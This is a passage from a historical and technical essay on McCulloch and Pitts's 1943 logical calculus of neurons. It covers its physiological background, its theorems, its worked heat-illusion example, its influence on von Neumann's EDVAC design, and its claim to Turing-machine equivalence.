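# The McCulloch-Pitts neural network of 1943: what it could compute and what it left unexplained about the brain

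## Nerve cells, logic and Turing machines before 1943

The McCulloch-Pitts neural network is a mathematical model of the nervous system. The American neurophysiologist and psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, then about twenty, published it in 1943 in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. The model represents each nerve cell as a formal neuron, a unit that fires or stays silent at each time step depending on a fixed threshold and the inputs that reached it one step earlier. Nets of these units carry out operations of logic. McCulloch and Pitts claimed that such nets, if given a tape to write on, can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Computer designers and the first researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the idea, while most neurobiologists ignored it. The mathematician John von Neumann admired the model and used it in his teaching,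 but in 1946 he objected that a model able to do everything doesn't explain how a brain does any particular thing.

That objection and the long argument that followed it draw on nerve cell physiology, elementary logic and the theory of computation.

### The nerve cell around 1940

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body (the soma) and a fibre called the axon, which carries signals away from it. Late in the nineteenth century, anatomists still disagreed about whether neurons were separate cells. Camillo Golgi had invented a silver stain that colours only a small share of the neurons in a tissue sample, so individual ones stand out, and he concluded that they merge into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and concluded that they are distinct cells. He could not see a gap between them but, as Bechtel (2023) recounts in *Minding the gap*, he inferred it from other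 evidence. For example, when an axon is cut off from its cell body, the decay stops at the boundary of the next cell. The two men shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, still disagreeing, and Cajal's view became the standard one.

In 1897 the British physiologist Charles Sherrington named the place where separate nerve cells make contact, and his term became "synapse". *The synapse* (Tansey, 2022) quotes letters in which he rejected "junction" because it suggested a passive union and he wanted a term for something active. In 1940 researchers still disagreed about what crosses the synapse. Some held that the electrical current in one neuron sets off a current in the next, and others that the first neuron releases a chemical. The chemical view prevailed only in the 1950s.

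The signal in the axon was better understood. This signal, the nerve impulse, is a brief electrical pulse that is all-or-none, meaning it occurs in full or not at all. Edgar Adrian, recording from single nerve fibres in the 1920s, found that a stronger stimulus makes the impulses more frequent, not larger. Theorists could treat each impulse as a yes and each silence as a no, or they could treat the number of impulses per second as a quantity that rises and falls smoothly. Adrian thought that the frequency carried the information. McCulloch and Pitts chose the single impulse, and much of the later criticism of their model stems from that choice.

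Their paper opens by summarising what else physiologists then believed. A neuron started an impulse only when excitation exceeded its threshold. Nobody knew of a case in which excitation through one synapse was enough; impulses had to arrive at several neighbouring synapses within about a quarter of a millisecond. After a synaptic delay of more than half a millisecond, the neuron sent out its own impulse. Straight after firing, it could not fire again however strong the stimulus, and its excitability then returned unevenly. Impulses travelled at under one metre per second in the thinnest axons and at over 150 in the thickest.

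Some nerves stop activity instead of starting it. Sherrington recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Inhibition as a Coordinative Factor* (1932), that when experimenters found a nerve that kept the heart muscle from contracting, the observation seemed too strange to believe, and physiologists took ten years to accept it. Inhibition inside the brain and spinal cord was much less settled. McCulloch and Pitts pointed to cases of inhibition that took less than a millisecond, too fast for the signal to pass through an intermediate neuron, and concluded that some synapses must inhibit directly. But the psychologist Donald Hebb later wrote, in a passage that appears in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, that the existence of neural inhibition "was not definitely known in 1949".

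### Propositional logic

Propositional logic deals with sentences that are either true or false, and with ways of joining them so that the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. George Boole put it into algebraic form in the nineteenth century. Three operations do most of the work:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | NOT A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
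| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

OR here includes the case where both sentences are true. Applying the operations repeatedly gives longer expressions, such as "A AND NOT B", which is true only in the second row. An expression can be true or false in each of the table's four rows, so there are sixteen possible columns for two sentences. AND, OR and NOT can produce all sixteen, and they can also produce every possible column for any larger number of sentences.

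This reasoning does not have to be done by a person. In 1938 the American engineer Claude Shannon showed that expressions of this kind describe electrical switching circuits, so a circuit can carry out each logical operation. Abraham (2002) notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that Shannon's work and that of McCulloch and Pitts were independent. A neuron that needs two simultaneous impulses to fire also behaves like AND. But a neuron takes time to respond, and a truth table does not represent time. A logic of neurons must therefore specify when each sentence is true, for example that neuron 3 fires now if neurons 1 and 2 both fired one synaptic delay ago.

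### Turing machines

In a 1936 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact meaning to calculating by rule. He considered how a person computes with pencil and paper, and broke the work into steps so small that carrying them out takes no mathematical knowledge. The result was an abstract device, the Turing machine, with a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

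The following table describes a machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts on the leftmost digit, in the state "seek".

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | halt |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | halt |

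Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The machine moves right over the four digits, meets a blank, steps back onto the last digit and changes to the "carry" state. It turns the last 1 into 0 and moves left, turns the next 1 into 0 and moves left again, then turns the 0 into 1 and halts. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The same six lines work for a number with a million digits, because the tape stores the number and the states only track the stage of the work. Later writers called the machine without its tape a finite automaton. It has a finite number of states and no external memory, which limits what it can do.

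A table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can go on a tape too. The six lines above, for example, could be written in some code, followed by the number 1011. A universal Turing machine has fixed rules for using such a description. It finds the line that matches the present state and symbol, makes the change that line prescribes, records the new state, and returns for the next line. The same machine can add one or multiply, depending on which table it is given, without being rebuilt.

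Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, distinguishes two of Turing's contributions. Turing proved that universal machines exist, each able to compute every function that any Turing machine can compute. He also argued that any function a person can calculate by following a definite procedure can be computed by a Turing machine. This second claim, now known as the Church-Turing thesis, links a mathematical definition to an informal idea and rests on argument rather than proof. In the sense that matters for nets of neurons, a kind of system is computationally universal if, suitably arranged, it can compute everything any Turing machine can.

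### What a system computes and how it does so

One way to multiply 13 by 24 is to start from zero and add 24 thirteen times. Another is to halve 13 repeatedly, ignoring remainders, while doubling 24, which gives the pairs 13 and 24, 6 and 48, 3 and 96, and 1 and 192. Adding the second numbers of the pairs whose first number is odd gives 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. Repeated addition also gives 312, and the two methods agree for every other pair of whole numbers.

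Two sealed boxes, one for each method, would thus have the same input-output function but different mechanisms. A mechanism is the actual parts of a system, their connections and their activities, by which it does a particular task. The same observed behaviour is compatible with many different mechanisms, which philosophers call underdetermination. Closer observation can rule some of them out. For 1,000 times 24, the first box performs a thousand additions, while the second needs only ten pairs of numbers, so we might well be able to distinguish them by timing them. But timing would not rule out a third method that happened to take as long as one of these, so someone would eventually have to look inside the box.

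In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch described a meeting at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44 at which he and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó had to advise on two imaginary "black boxes" captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when someone opened it. The task was to find out, for the second, "what it does and how it does it". The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed feeding random noise into the input and recording what came out. That is a sensible way to learn what the box does, but it may not reveal how. The theory that McCulloch and Pitts had just published did not remove this difficulty. By their own account, if one loop-free net can produce a behaviour, so can indefinitely many nets wired differently.

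### McCulloch's psychons and Rashevsky's equations

McCulloch (1898–1969) came to the brain from philosophy. As a student in 1917, he told a teacher that he wanted to know what a number is, that a man may know it, and what a man is, that he may know a number. In *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It* (1960), McCulloch recalled that in 1923 he set out to invent the simplest possible mental event, which he called the "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and it happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence implied that of its cause. It passed this implication on to later psychons, and psychons could combine into the equivalents of more complicated propositions. In 1929 it struck him that the all-or-none impulses of neurons might be such events. This account comes from McCulloch's later memoirs. Piccinini found no papers from the time, so the early theory may have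 been less tidy than McCulloch remembered.

McCulloch was trying to label every impulse with a time and trace it to its causes, but he could not make this work for loops. When a chain of neurons leads back to its own beginning, an impulse can go round and round, so some events seemed to be among their own causes. He spent much of the 1930s at Yale studying the wiring of real brains. With the Dutch physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne, he put strychnine on one small area of an animal's cortex and recorded where else electrical spikes appeared. Often the effect ran only one way, from area A to area B but not back. So McCulloch had years of experimental work on the cortex behind him when he later reduced neurons to logical switches, and the simplification was deliberate.

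Mathematical work on nerve nets was meanwhile well under way at the University of Chicago. Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist from Ukraine, wanted mathematical biology to relate to experimental biology as mathematical physics relates to experimental physics. When people complained that his idealised cells did not exist, he replied that physicists get practical results by studying point masses and ideal fluids, which do not exist either. Not all of his colleagues were persuaded. According to a story that Abraham repeats, the head of the physiology department came into Rashevsky's office and asked where his apparatus was, and Rashevsky replied that he was a mathematical biologist.

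His theory of excitation used two quantities, an exciting factor *e* and an inhibiting factor *i*. In its linear form, for a stimulus of strength *S*, it reads:

d*e*/d*t* = *KS* − *k*(*e* − *e*₀)

d*i*/d*t* = *MS* − *m*(*i* − *i*₀)

Here *e*₀ and *i*₀ are the resting values and the other letters are constants. The stimulus raises both factors, each returns towards rest at its own rate, and the fibre responds when *e* overtakes *i*. If *e* rises quickly but *i* eventually rises higher, the fibre responds when the stimulus begins and then stops. For nets of fibres, Rashevsky let the incoming fibres determine *e* and *i*, which then determined how often the outgoing fibres fired. He offered mechanisms of this kind for conditioned reflexes, for telling larger from smaller, and even for "rational learning and thinking". His associate Alston Householder worked out the steady activity of nets with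 closed loops.

Pitts (1923–1969) joined this group as a teenager. He had run away from home at about fifteen, attended lectures in Chicago without enrolling, and studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In papers of 1942 and 1943 he generalised Householder's results and also asked how a net reaches a steady state and whether that state is stable. To simplify the mathematics, he assumed that every fibre takes the same time to pass on its effect, and used that time as his unit. He also posed what he called the inverse network problem, which is to construct a net that produces a given pattern of activity over time, and he solved a special case. With his friend Jerome Lettvin, a medical student, he wrote a parody, a set of differential equations for the intensity of emotion and of activity in psychosis. Rashevsky's journal printed it, and according to Lettvin nobody noticed the joke,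 which suggests that readers did not check such equations closely against patients.

The Chicago work shows that neural network research began before 1943, although popular histories often start it in that year. Researchers were already using loops, thresholds, inhibition and even a uniform time step, but not logic or computability. Lettvin remembered Pitts thinking of the brain as a logical machine before he met McCulloch, but Piccinini finds no support for this in the papers Pitts wrote alone, and credits McCulloch with bringing logic into the partnership. Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, likewise says the new step was equating the operations of reason with those of two-valued neurons. McCulloch had read Turing's paper by the early 1940s and said in 1948 that it had led him in the right direction.

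McCulloch recalled meeting Pitts in 1941, when he presented his ideas to Rashevsky's seminar. Pitts was working on closed loops and had the mathematics that McCulloch lacked. He moved in with the McCulloch family, and the two men worked on the theory for about two years. They published it in December 1943 in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which Rashevsky had founded to publish his group's equations. Rashevsky later judged the logical calculus the better mathematical tool for describing how neurons act on one another.

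## The 1943 paper: building logic out of idealised neurons

McCulloch and Pitts wanted to calculate what a given net will do, and to find a net that behaves in a specified way, if one exists. Householder and Pitts had answered similar questions with equations for the frequency of impulses. In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts instead wrote a logical formula for each neuron that specifies the exact time steps at which it fires. To get formulas that simple, they had to idealise the neuron.

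### The five assumptions

They assumed that:

1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none.
2. A neuron fires when a certain fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment. That number does not depend on what the neuron did before, or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. A single active inhibitory synapse keeps the neuron from firing at that moment.
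5. The structure of the net does not change.

Physiologists of the time accepted the all-or-none assumption. The fixed threshold contradicts the paper's opening pages, where McCulloch and Pitts describe how a neuron's excitability changes after each impulse. The assumption that the net never changes conflicts with learning, which they took to be a lasting change in the nervous system. Experiment had not yet shown whether inhibition blocks a neuron outright or merely makes it harder to excite, and they chose outright blocking because it suited the calculus. Piccinini also counts absolute inhibition among the assumptions they admitted to be false, but their wording was more guarded.

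The model depends most on its assumption about delay. Thick axons conduct faster than thin ones but are usually longer, so McCulloch and Pitts argued that conduction time has little effect on when impulses arrive. They then assumed that all neurons in the net act in step, as Pitts had in his earlier papers, so that events in one interval depend only on those in the interval before. This lets logic replace differential equations, but they offered no evidence that real neurons act in step.

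McCulloch had reasons for wanting such a simple neuron. Abraham describes the influence of the Yale philosopher Filmer Northrop, who held that a science matures when it moves from collecting data to deducing results from a few first principles, and that biology was just reaching that stage. McCulloch later recalled that he and Pitts had made formal neurons "deliberately as impoverished" as they could. In a 1943 letter quoted by Piccinini, he explained that they had left out the nervous system's irregularities because these lead "rather to a theory of error than a theory of knowledge". According to Lettvin, McCulloch knew that the calculus "was not even a caricature of any existing nervous process". He thought that devising a possible assembly of idealised neurons was a greater achievement than accurately describing a known circuit would have been, and nobody had such a description.

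### Four small nets

In modern notation, the firing rule is:

*N*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 if Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *N*ⱼ(*t* − 1) > *θ*ᵢ and no neuron that inhibits neuron *i* fired at *t* − 1

*N*ᵢ(*t*) = 0 otherwise

Here *N*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if neuron *i* fires at step *t*, *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of excitatory synapses that neuron *j* has on neuron *i*, and *θ*ᵢ is the threshold. McCulloch and Pitts wrote the same rule without arithmetic. They listed every group of input neurons whose synapses together exceed the threshold, joined the members of each group with AND, joined the groups with OR, and added the condition that every inhibiting neuron must be silent. Suppose neurons A, B and C each have one synapse on D, and D's threshold is 1, so D needs two active synapses to fire. D fires if (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C) was true one step earlier.

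With the threshold at 1 throughout, four small nets supply all the parts the theory needs:

| Operation | Excitatory synapses | Inhibitory synapses | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | two from neuron 1 on neuron 2 | none | *N*₂(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) |
| OR | two each from neurons 1 and 2 on neuron 3 | none | *N*₃(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) OR *N*₂(*t*−1) |
| AND | one each from neurons 1 and 2 on neuron 3 | none | *N*₃(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) AND *N*₂(*t*−1) |
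| AND-NOT | two from neuron 1 on neuron 3 | one from neuron 2 on neuron 3 | *N*₃(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) AND NOT *N*₂(*t*−1) |

OR and AND differ only in how many synapses each fibre has. AND-NOT requires inhibition. If all synapses are excitatory, an extra impulse can never stop a neuron from firing, so no such net can fire for A alone and stay silent for A and B together. McCulloch and Pitts cited physiological evidence for inhibitory synapses, though not from the cortex in particular, so they were extending a known effect rather than predicting an unknown one. The computer scientist Manuel Blum, in *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas* (1977), therefore simplifies a little when he calls this a success for theory, in which inhibition was shown to be mathematically necessary before neurophysiologists found any evidence of it in the cortex.

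The table omits plain NOT because a formal neuron that receives no impulses stays silent. A net without circles therefore cannot fire exactly when all its inputs are silent, unless something outside feeds it a constant stream of impulses. By Theorem III, a net can realise an expression only if the expression is false when all its elementary parts are false. Of the sixteen possible truth-table columns for two sentences, eight have "false" in the row where both sentences are false, and the nets can realise those eight.

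### A formula for every net and a net for every formula

Theorem I covers nets without circles. In such a net every neuron's firing has a formula that mentions only the input neurons, meaning those on which no other neuron in the net has a synapse. The proof is repeated substitution. Take a net with inputs 1 and 2, in which neuron 3 computes OR, neuron 4 computes AND, and neuron 5 fires for 3 AND NOT 4. The rule for neuron 5 is:

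*N*₅(*t*) = *N*₃(*t*−1) AND NOT *N*₄(*t*−1)

Replacing *N*₃ and *N*₄ by their own formulas gives:

*N*₅(*t*) = [*N*₁(*t*−2) OR *N*₂(*t*−2)] AND NOT [*N*₁(*t*−2) AND *N*₂(*t*−2)]

So neuron 5 fires if exactly one of the inputs fired two steps ago. In a larger net without circles, the substitution takes longer but must end, because every path leads back to the inputs.

Theorem II is the converse. Some net without circles realises every expression built from delay, OR, AND and AND-NOT. The builder works outwards from the innermost brackets, using one small net for each operation. Each operation takes one time step, so shorter branches need extra delay neurons to make the impulses arrive together. In A OR (B AND C), for example, A needs one delay neuron because the AND neuron takes a step to respond. The final output may come later than the expression specifies, so McCulloch and Pitts counted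 an expression as realised if some neuron fires for it after a fixed delay.

A corollary that mattered to McCulloch and Pitts is that, for any pattern of firing and silence across a set of neurons except complete silence, one can add a single neuron that fires exactly when that pattern occurs.

Differently wired nets can realise the same expression, as "one or the other, but not both" also shows. In a second net for this expression, neuron 3 computes 1 AND NOT 2, neuron 4 computes 2 AND NOT 1, and neuron 5 fires for 3 OR 4. Both nets have three neurons besides the inputs and produce their output after two steps, so neither the behaviour nor its timing can distinguish them. An electrode could, because when both inputs fire, neurons 3 and 4 both fire in the first net and both stay silent in the second.

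### The heat illusion

The paper contains one worked example from psychology. When a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. When it stays longer, the person feels cold. McCulloch and Pitts took neuron 1 as a heat receptor, neuron 2 as a cold receptor, and neurons 3 and 4 as neurons whose firing goes with the sensations of heat and cold. They required:

*N*₃(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) OR [*N*₂(*t*−3) AND NOT *N*₂(*t*−2)]

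*N*₄(*t*) = *N*₂(*t*−2) AND *N*₂(*t*−1)

The net needs two further neurons, a and b. Neuron a repeats the activity of the cold receptor, neuron 2, one step later. Neuron 4 fires for a AND 2, when the receptor has fired twice in a row. Neuron b fires for a AND NOT 2, when the receptor fired and then stopped. Neuron 3 fires for 1 OR b.

The next table shows how the net responds to a brief cooling, in which the cold receptor fires once, and a sustained one, in which it fires four times. The heat receptor does not fire in either case. A 1 means that the neuron fires.

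| Cooling | Neuron | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustained | 2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
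| Sustained | a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustained | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustained | 3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sustained | 4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brief cooling produces the intended result, heat at step 4 and no cold. Sustained cooling produces cold at steps 3 to 5, but the heat neuron then fires at step 7. It fires because the cold receptor had fired three steps earlier, at step 4, but not two steps earlier, at step 5, which makes the bracketed part of the formula true. The same thing happens three steps after the end of any cooling, however long.

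McCulloch and Pitts wrote that with longer contact the sensation is "only of cold, with no preliminary warmth". Their net gives no preliminary warmth, but it still signals heat when the cold ends, because its formula detects that cooling has ended and not that it was short. In Piccinini's account, neuron 3 responds when the cold receptor "fires once and then immediately stops firing". McCulloch and Pitts needed this condition, but their formula does not express it. Adding AND NOT *N*₂(*t*−4) inside the bracket would fix the formula by requiring silence before the impulse as well. The net would need only one more delay neuron, with an inhibitory synapse on b.

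The slip does not affect Theorem II, which guarantees a net for both the printed formula and the corrected one. But it suggests reading the example as one possible mechanism, which is how McCulloch and Pitts presented it. They reported no recordings from skin receptors, and they made the required persistence of cold two steps long "for simplicity". They concluded only that what a person perceives depends on the structure of the net between the senses and the sensation, and added that other assumptions about the receptors would give the same illusion with different nets.

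### Putting back what the assumptions leave out

McCulloch and Pitts used four theorems of equivalence to argue that their results matter even if the assumptions are partly false. Each theorem shows that a net of formal neurons can imitate a property that real neurons have or might have but formal neurons lack.

Theorem IV shows that inhibition that only raises a neuron's threshold can be replaced by absolute inhibition, and vice versa. Suppose that neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone can fire neuron 4 while neuron 1 is silent, but that both are needed when neuron 1 is active. This condition is a permitted expression, so by Theorem II a net with absolute inhibition can realise it, one step later. The reverse replacement is easier, because an inhibiting fibre with enough synapses raises the threshold so high that the neuron cannot fire.

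Theorem V covers what McCulloch and Pitts called extinction, the rise in a neuron's threshold after it fires. Chains of one, two, three and more neurons lead from the neuron back to itself and end in inhibitory synapses. Each chain delivers its inhibition at a different step, and its number of inhibitory synapses matches how far the threshold has risen by then. These chains are circles, although the theorem appears in the part of the paper on nets without circles.

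Theorem VI deals with neurons that seem to add up impulses arriving at different times. If the first of two impulses passes through delay neurons and the second takes a direct fibre, both can reach the same cell together, so the cell only has to add simultaneous impulses. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that physiologists who saw a large group of neurons adding up impulses over time therefore could not conclude that any single neuron in it did so.

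Theorem VII deals with learning. McCulloch and Pitts imagined a fibre that cannot excite a neuron at first, but permanently gains the ability to do so if it is ever active while the neuron fires. They replaced it with a fixed net. In this net, neuron 3 fires if neuron 2 has just fired, or if neuron 1 has just fired and neurons 1 and 2 fired together at some time in the past. Neuron 1 could stand for a bell and neuron 2 for food. When bell and food coincide, an impulse starts travelling round a circle of neurons and continues for ever, which records the event without changing any synapse.

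That would be an implausible account of memory, and McCulloch and Pitts did not believe it. They wrote that learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, and they took it to be an enduring change in the nervous system. They attributed temporary changes in excitability to continuous electrical and chemical processes. "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", they insisted. The theorems support a narrower claim, that these complications do not enlarge the set of input-output relations that nets can have, and they support it well, with two gaps. The equivalence holds "save for time", so it fails wherever the exact time impulses take to pass through the net matters. And no theorem covers the assumption of a common time step, on which the whole calculus depends.

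### Circles, and a logician's review

The paradox that McCulloch had met in loops disappears once each firing has its own time step. If neuron 2 excites itself and neuron 1 can also excite it, then:

*N*₂(*t*) = *N*₁(*t*−1) OR *N*₂(*t*−1)

Each firing of neuron 2 now has an earlier cause. Once neuron 1 has fired, neuron 2 fires for ever, so its firing shows that neuron 1 has fired, but not when. Formulas for nets with circles therefore need phrases such as "at some past time". Theorem X gives rules for adding these phrases, including "at every past time" and "at every *n*th step". A ring of *n* neurons serves as the counter for the last of these.

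Pitts did most of this work, using techniques that McCulloch admitted he did not understand. Few others have understood them either. McCulloch and Pitts themselves called the argument sketchy, and Piccinini finds it obscure, mistaken in places and "almost impenetrable". This part ends with the remark, given without proof, that nets with a tape can compute the same things as Turing machines.

Frederic Fitch, a Yale logician whose lectures McCulloch had attended, reviewed the paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1944. McCulloch had urged him to work on the logic of nerve nets. According to Piccinini, Fitch was the first to complain about the treatment of circles. He also objected that the "logical calculus" of the title was not quite a calculus. In logic, a calculus has a grammar, which settles what counts as an expression, and rules for deriving some expressions from others. McCulloch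 and Pitts supplied a grammar and a way of matching expressions to nets, but no rules of derivation.

A net without circles computes whether one particular compound sentence is true of its inputs. Deriving new sentences from old ones by rule, as someone does in a proof, requires more than this, and the theorems about such nets do not show how neurons might do it.

### From impulses to ideas

McCulloch also wanted the calculus to connect psychological and physical accounts of the mind. In May 1943 he told the Illinois Psychiatric Society that medicine had split into a psychoanalytic group, which spoke of ideas and intentions, and an organic group, which spoke of matter and energy, and that the two found it hard to talk to each other. Even Sherrington had failed to connect the two sets of terms, writing in a 1940 book that mind "goes more ghostly than a ghost". In the paper that December, McCulloch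 and Pitts quoted the phrase and declared it out of date. The "formal" and the "final" aspects of mental activity, they wrote, "are rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology".

McCulloch and Pitts used "the final aspect" to mean purpose. A system behaves as if it had a goal when it acts to reduce the difference between its input and some activity inside the net. The body has many such systems, including those that keep its internal conditions steady. McCulloch credited this part of the solution to Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who published a paper on feedback and purposive behaviour in 1943.

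The formal aspect consists of ideas and reasoning, and the argument about it rests on the theorems. In a net without circles, a neuron fires if and only if its inputs met a definite condition a fixed number of steps earlier. Anyone who knew the wiring of the heat-illusion net could infer from an impulse in neuron 4 that the cold receptor had just fired twice in a row. The impulse carries that information whether or not anyone draws the inference, and later neurons combine it with other information according to the rules of AND, OR and AND-NOT. If having an idea means being in a state that stands for some condition in the world, and reasoning means passing between such states in ways that preserve truth, then nets of neurons can do both without the help of a nonphysical mind. McCulloch expressed the central idea in a letter of February 1943, writing that neuronal activity stands to the outside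 world as a proposition stands to "that to which it proposes".

A logician can describe impulses with propositions, but this does not show that the impulses have propositional content, meaning that they are about something and can be true or false of it. *N*₂(5) is a theorist's sentence about a neuron. Shannon's switching circuits obey the same logic. For example, a staircase lamp with a switch on each floor implements "one or the other, but not both", and its light carries information about the switches, but nobody thinks the lamp has an idea of them.

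The heat illusion makes the difficulty clearer. McCulloch treated an impulse as a proposition that its adequate stimulus, the condition sufficient to produce it, had occurred. For neuron 3, that condition is "warmth just now, or cold that has just ended". When brief cooling fires neuron 3, this proposition is true, yet the person is mistaken, feeling heat where there is none. The impulse can be mistaken only if it means "heat" rather than the full condition, and nothing in the wiring determines that it does. McCulloch and Pitts supplied that meaning themselves by stipulating that the neuron's activity "implies a sensation of heat".

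Perhaps the meaning depends on what usually fires the neuron, or on what the rest of the brain does with the impulse. Either answer would be a further theory that the 1943 paper does not contain. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never explicitly stated the problem of how mental states get their content, and that writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss it openly only in the late 1960s. He calls the inference from logical form to content "dubious at best", which seems right, because the theorems prove only that nets of idealised neurons can have the structure of some logical relations, not that a net with this structure has ideas.

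McCulloch and Pitts were more careful when they returned to the subject in a later paper. *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity* offers theories that "may lead to an understanding" of ideas and purposes, and describes the approach as "extremely atomistic".

Even in 1943, McCulloch and Pitts set limits to what an observer could learn. Given the wiring and the present state of every neuron, an observer can calculate the next state but often not the previous one, since an OR neuron fires in the same way whichever input excited it. They told psychiatrists to take comfort from this, because "for prognosis, history is never necessary". This is little comfort, since a psychiatrist who wants to do without the patient's history needs the complete net and the state of every cell in it instead. They also conceded that behaviour will not reveal the net, because many imaginable nets fit any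 sample of behaviour and only one of them exists. Von Neumann later used this point against the model.

### The EDVAC report

Many nets can realise the same expression, which is no problem for a computer designer, who can pick the cheapest to build. Von Neumann, to whom Wiener had introduced the paper, used it to design a computer in the spring of 1945, in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for the successor to ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer. The historians Haigh and Priestley note in Communications of the ACM that the 1943 paper is the only work he cited. He drew the computing circuits in a notation based on abstract neurons, and called the machine's main components "organs" and its storage "memory".

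Binary addition shows why the notation suited him. When two binary digits are added, the sum digit is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and there is a carry if both are 1. The three-neuron net described earlier gives the sum digit, and a single AND neuron gives the carry. The sum takes two steps and the carry only one, so a delay neuron is needed to make the carry arrive with the sum. A computer's designer can impose this timing, but it is awkward to justify in a brain.

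Haigh and Priestley conclude that von Neumann found the 1943 paper's neurons a convenient way to describe digital logic, but did not take the machine's architecture from them. Engineers already had Shannon's work on switching circuits, and ENIAC's builders had made considerable progress without using Shannon's work or the neurons. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar describe the paper as the common origin of digital computers and neural networks, but the evidence supports a smaller claim for computers.

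Von Neumann was nonetheless keen to spread the notation. In a set of lectures that Haigh and Priestley date to mid-to-late 1945, he gave "The Logic of Pitts" more than twice the space he gave to Turing machines, and used it to draw a memory, an adder and a counter. Calvin Mooers, who joined a computer project at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory that August, remembered him presenting the same material to the team there. Mooers wrote that they were not "intellectually ready" for it because the language did not come from electronics. He himself came round to the notation, and in March 1946 he began using it to sketch a "thinking machine". Shortly after that summer, his superior told him to work on something more useful.

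## Can such nets compute everything? The Turing claim and Kleene's answer

McCulloch and Pitts devoted one paragraph to Turing machines, just after their last theorem. It contains three main claims:

- A net with a tape, neurons that read the tape, and neurons that write on it and move it can compute only the numbers that a Turing machine can compute.
- Such a net can compute every one of those numbers.
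- A net with circles but no tape can compute some of those numbers, "but no others, and not all of them".

McCulloch and Pitts wrote that all this is "easily shown", but they gave no proof. They also did not define what it means for a net to compute a number. Turing had defined it for his machines as printing the number's digits one after another without end. Another clause, "that nets with circles can be computed by such a net", makes no sense as written, because a net is not a number. They may have meant that a net with a tape can simulate a net with circles.

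### Nets with a tape

The claims about nets with a tape are easy to prove. A net of *n* neurons has at most 2ⁿ joint states, since each neuron either fires or stays silent. What the net does next depends only on its present state and what it reads. Anyone who knows the wiring can therefore write its whole behaviour as a finite table of rules. A finite table of rules with a tape is a Turing machine.

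The machine described earlier that adds one to a binary number illustrates the converse. Its table has two working states, "seek" and "carry", and six lines. The net needs one neuron for each symbol it can read (0, 1 or blank), one for each working state, and one for each line of the table. The neuron for the line "carry, 1" fires when the "carry" neuron and the "1" neuron fire together. Its impulses go to the motor neurons that write 0 and move one square left, and back to the "carry" neuron, so the net is in the right state when the next symbol arrives. The lines that end in "halt" send no impulse to either state neuron, so the net stops firing.

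Delay neurons also have to hold the state until the tape has moved, and an impulse from outside has to start the "seek" neuron, because a silent net stays silent. The same method turns any finite table into a net, including the table of a universal Turing machine. A single net can therefore compute everything that Turing machines can, if it has a tape that provides unlimited storage and holds a description of the machine to be simulated.

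The paragraph also mistakenly lists two "equivalents" of Turing's definition, the logician Alonzo Church's λ-definability and "Kleene's primitive recursiveness". Only the first is equivalent; the second is narrower. A function is primitive recursive if it can be computed using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start, as in multiplication by repeated addition. Some computable functions require an open-ended search. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had described a computable function that grows faster than any primitive recursive one. McCulloch and Pitts presumably meant general recursiveness, which allows open-ended searches, and they would probably have noticed the mistake if they had written out a proof.

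### How the claim grew

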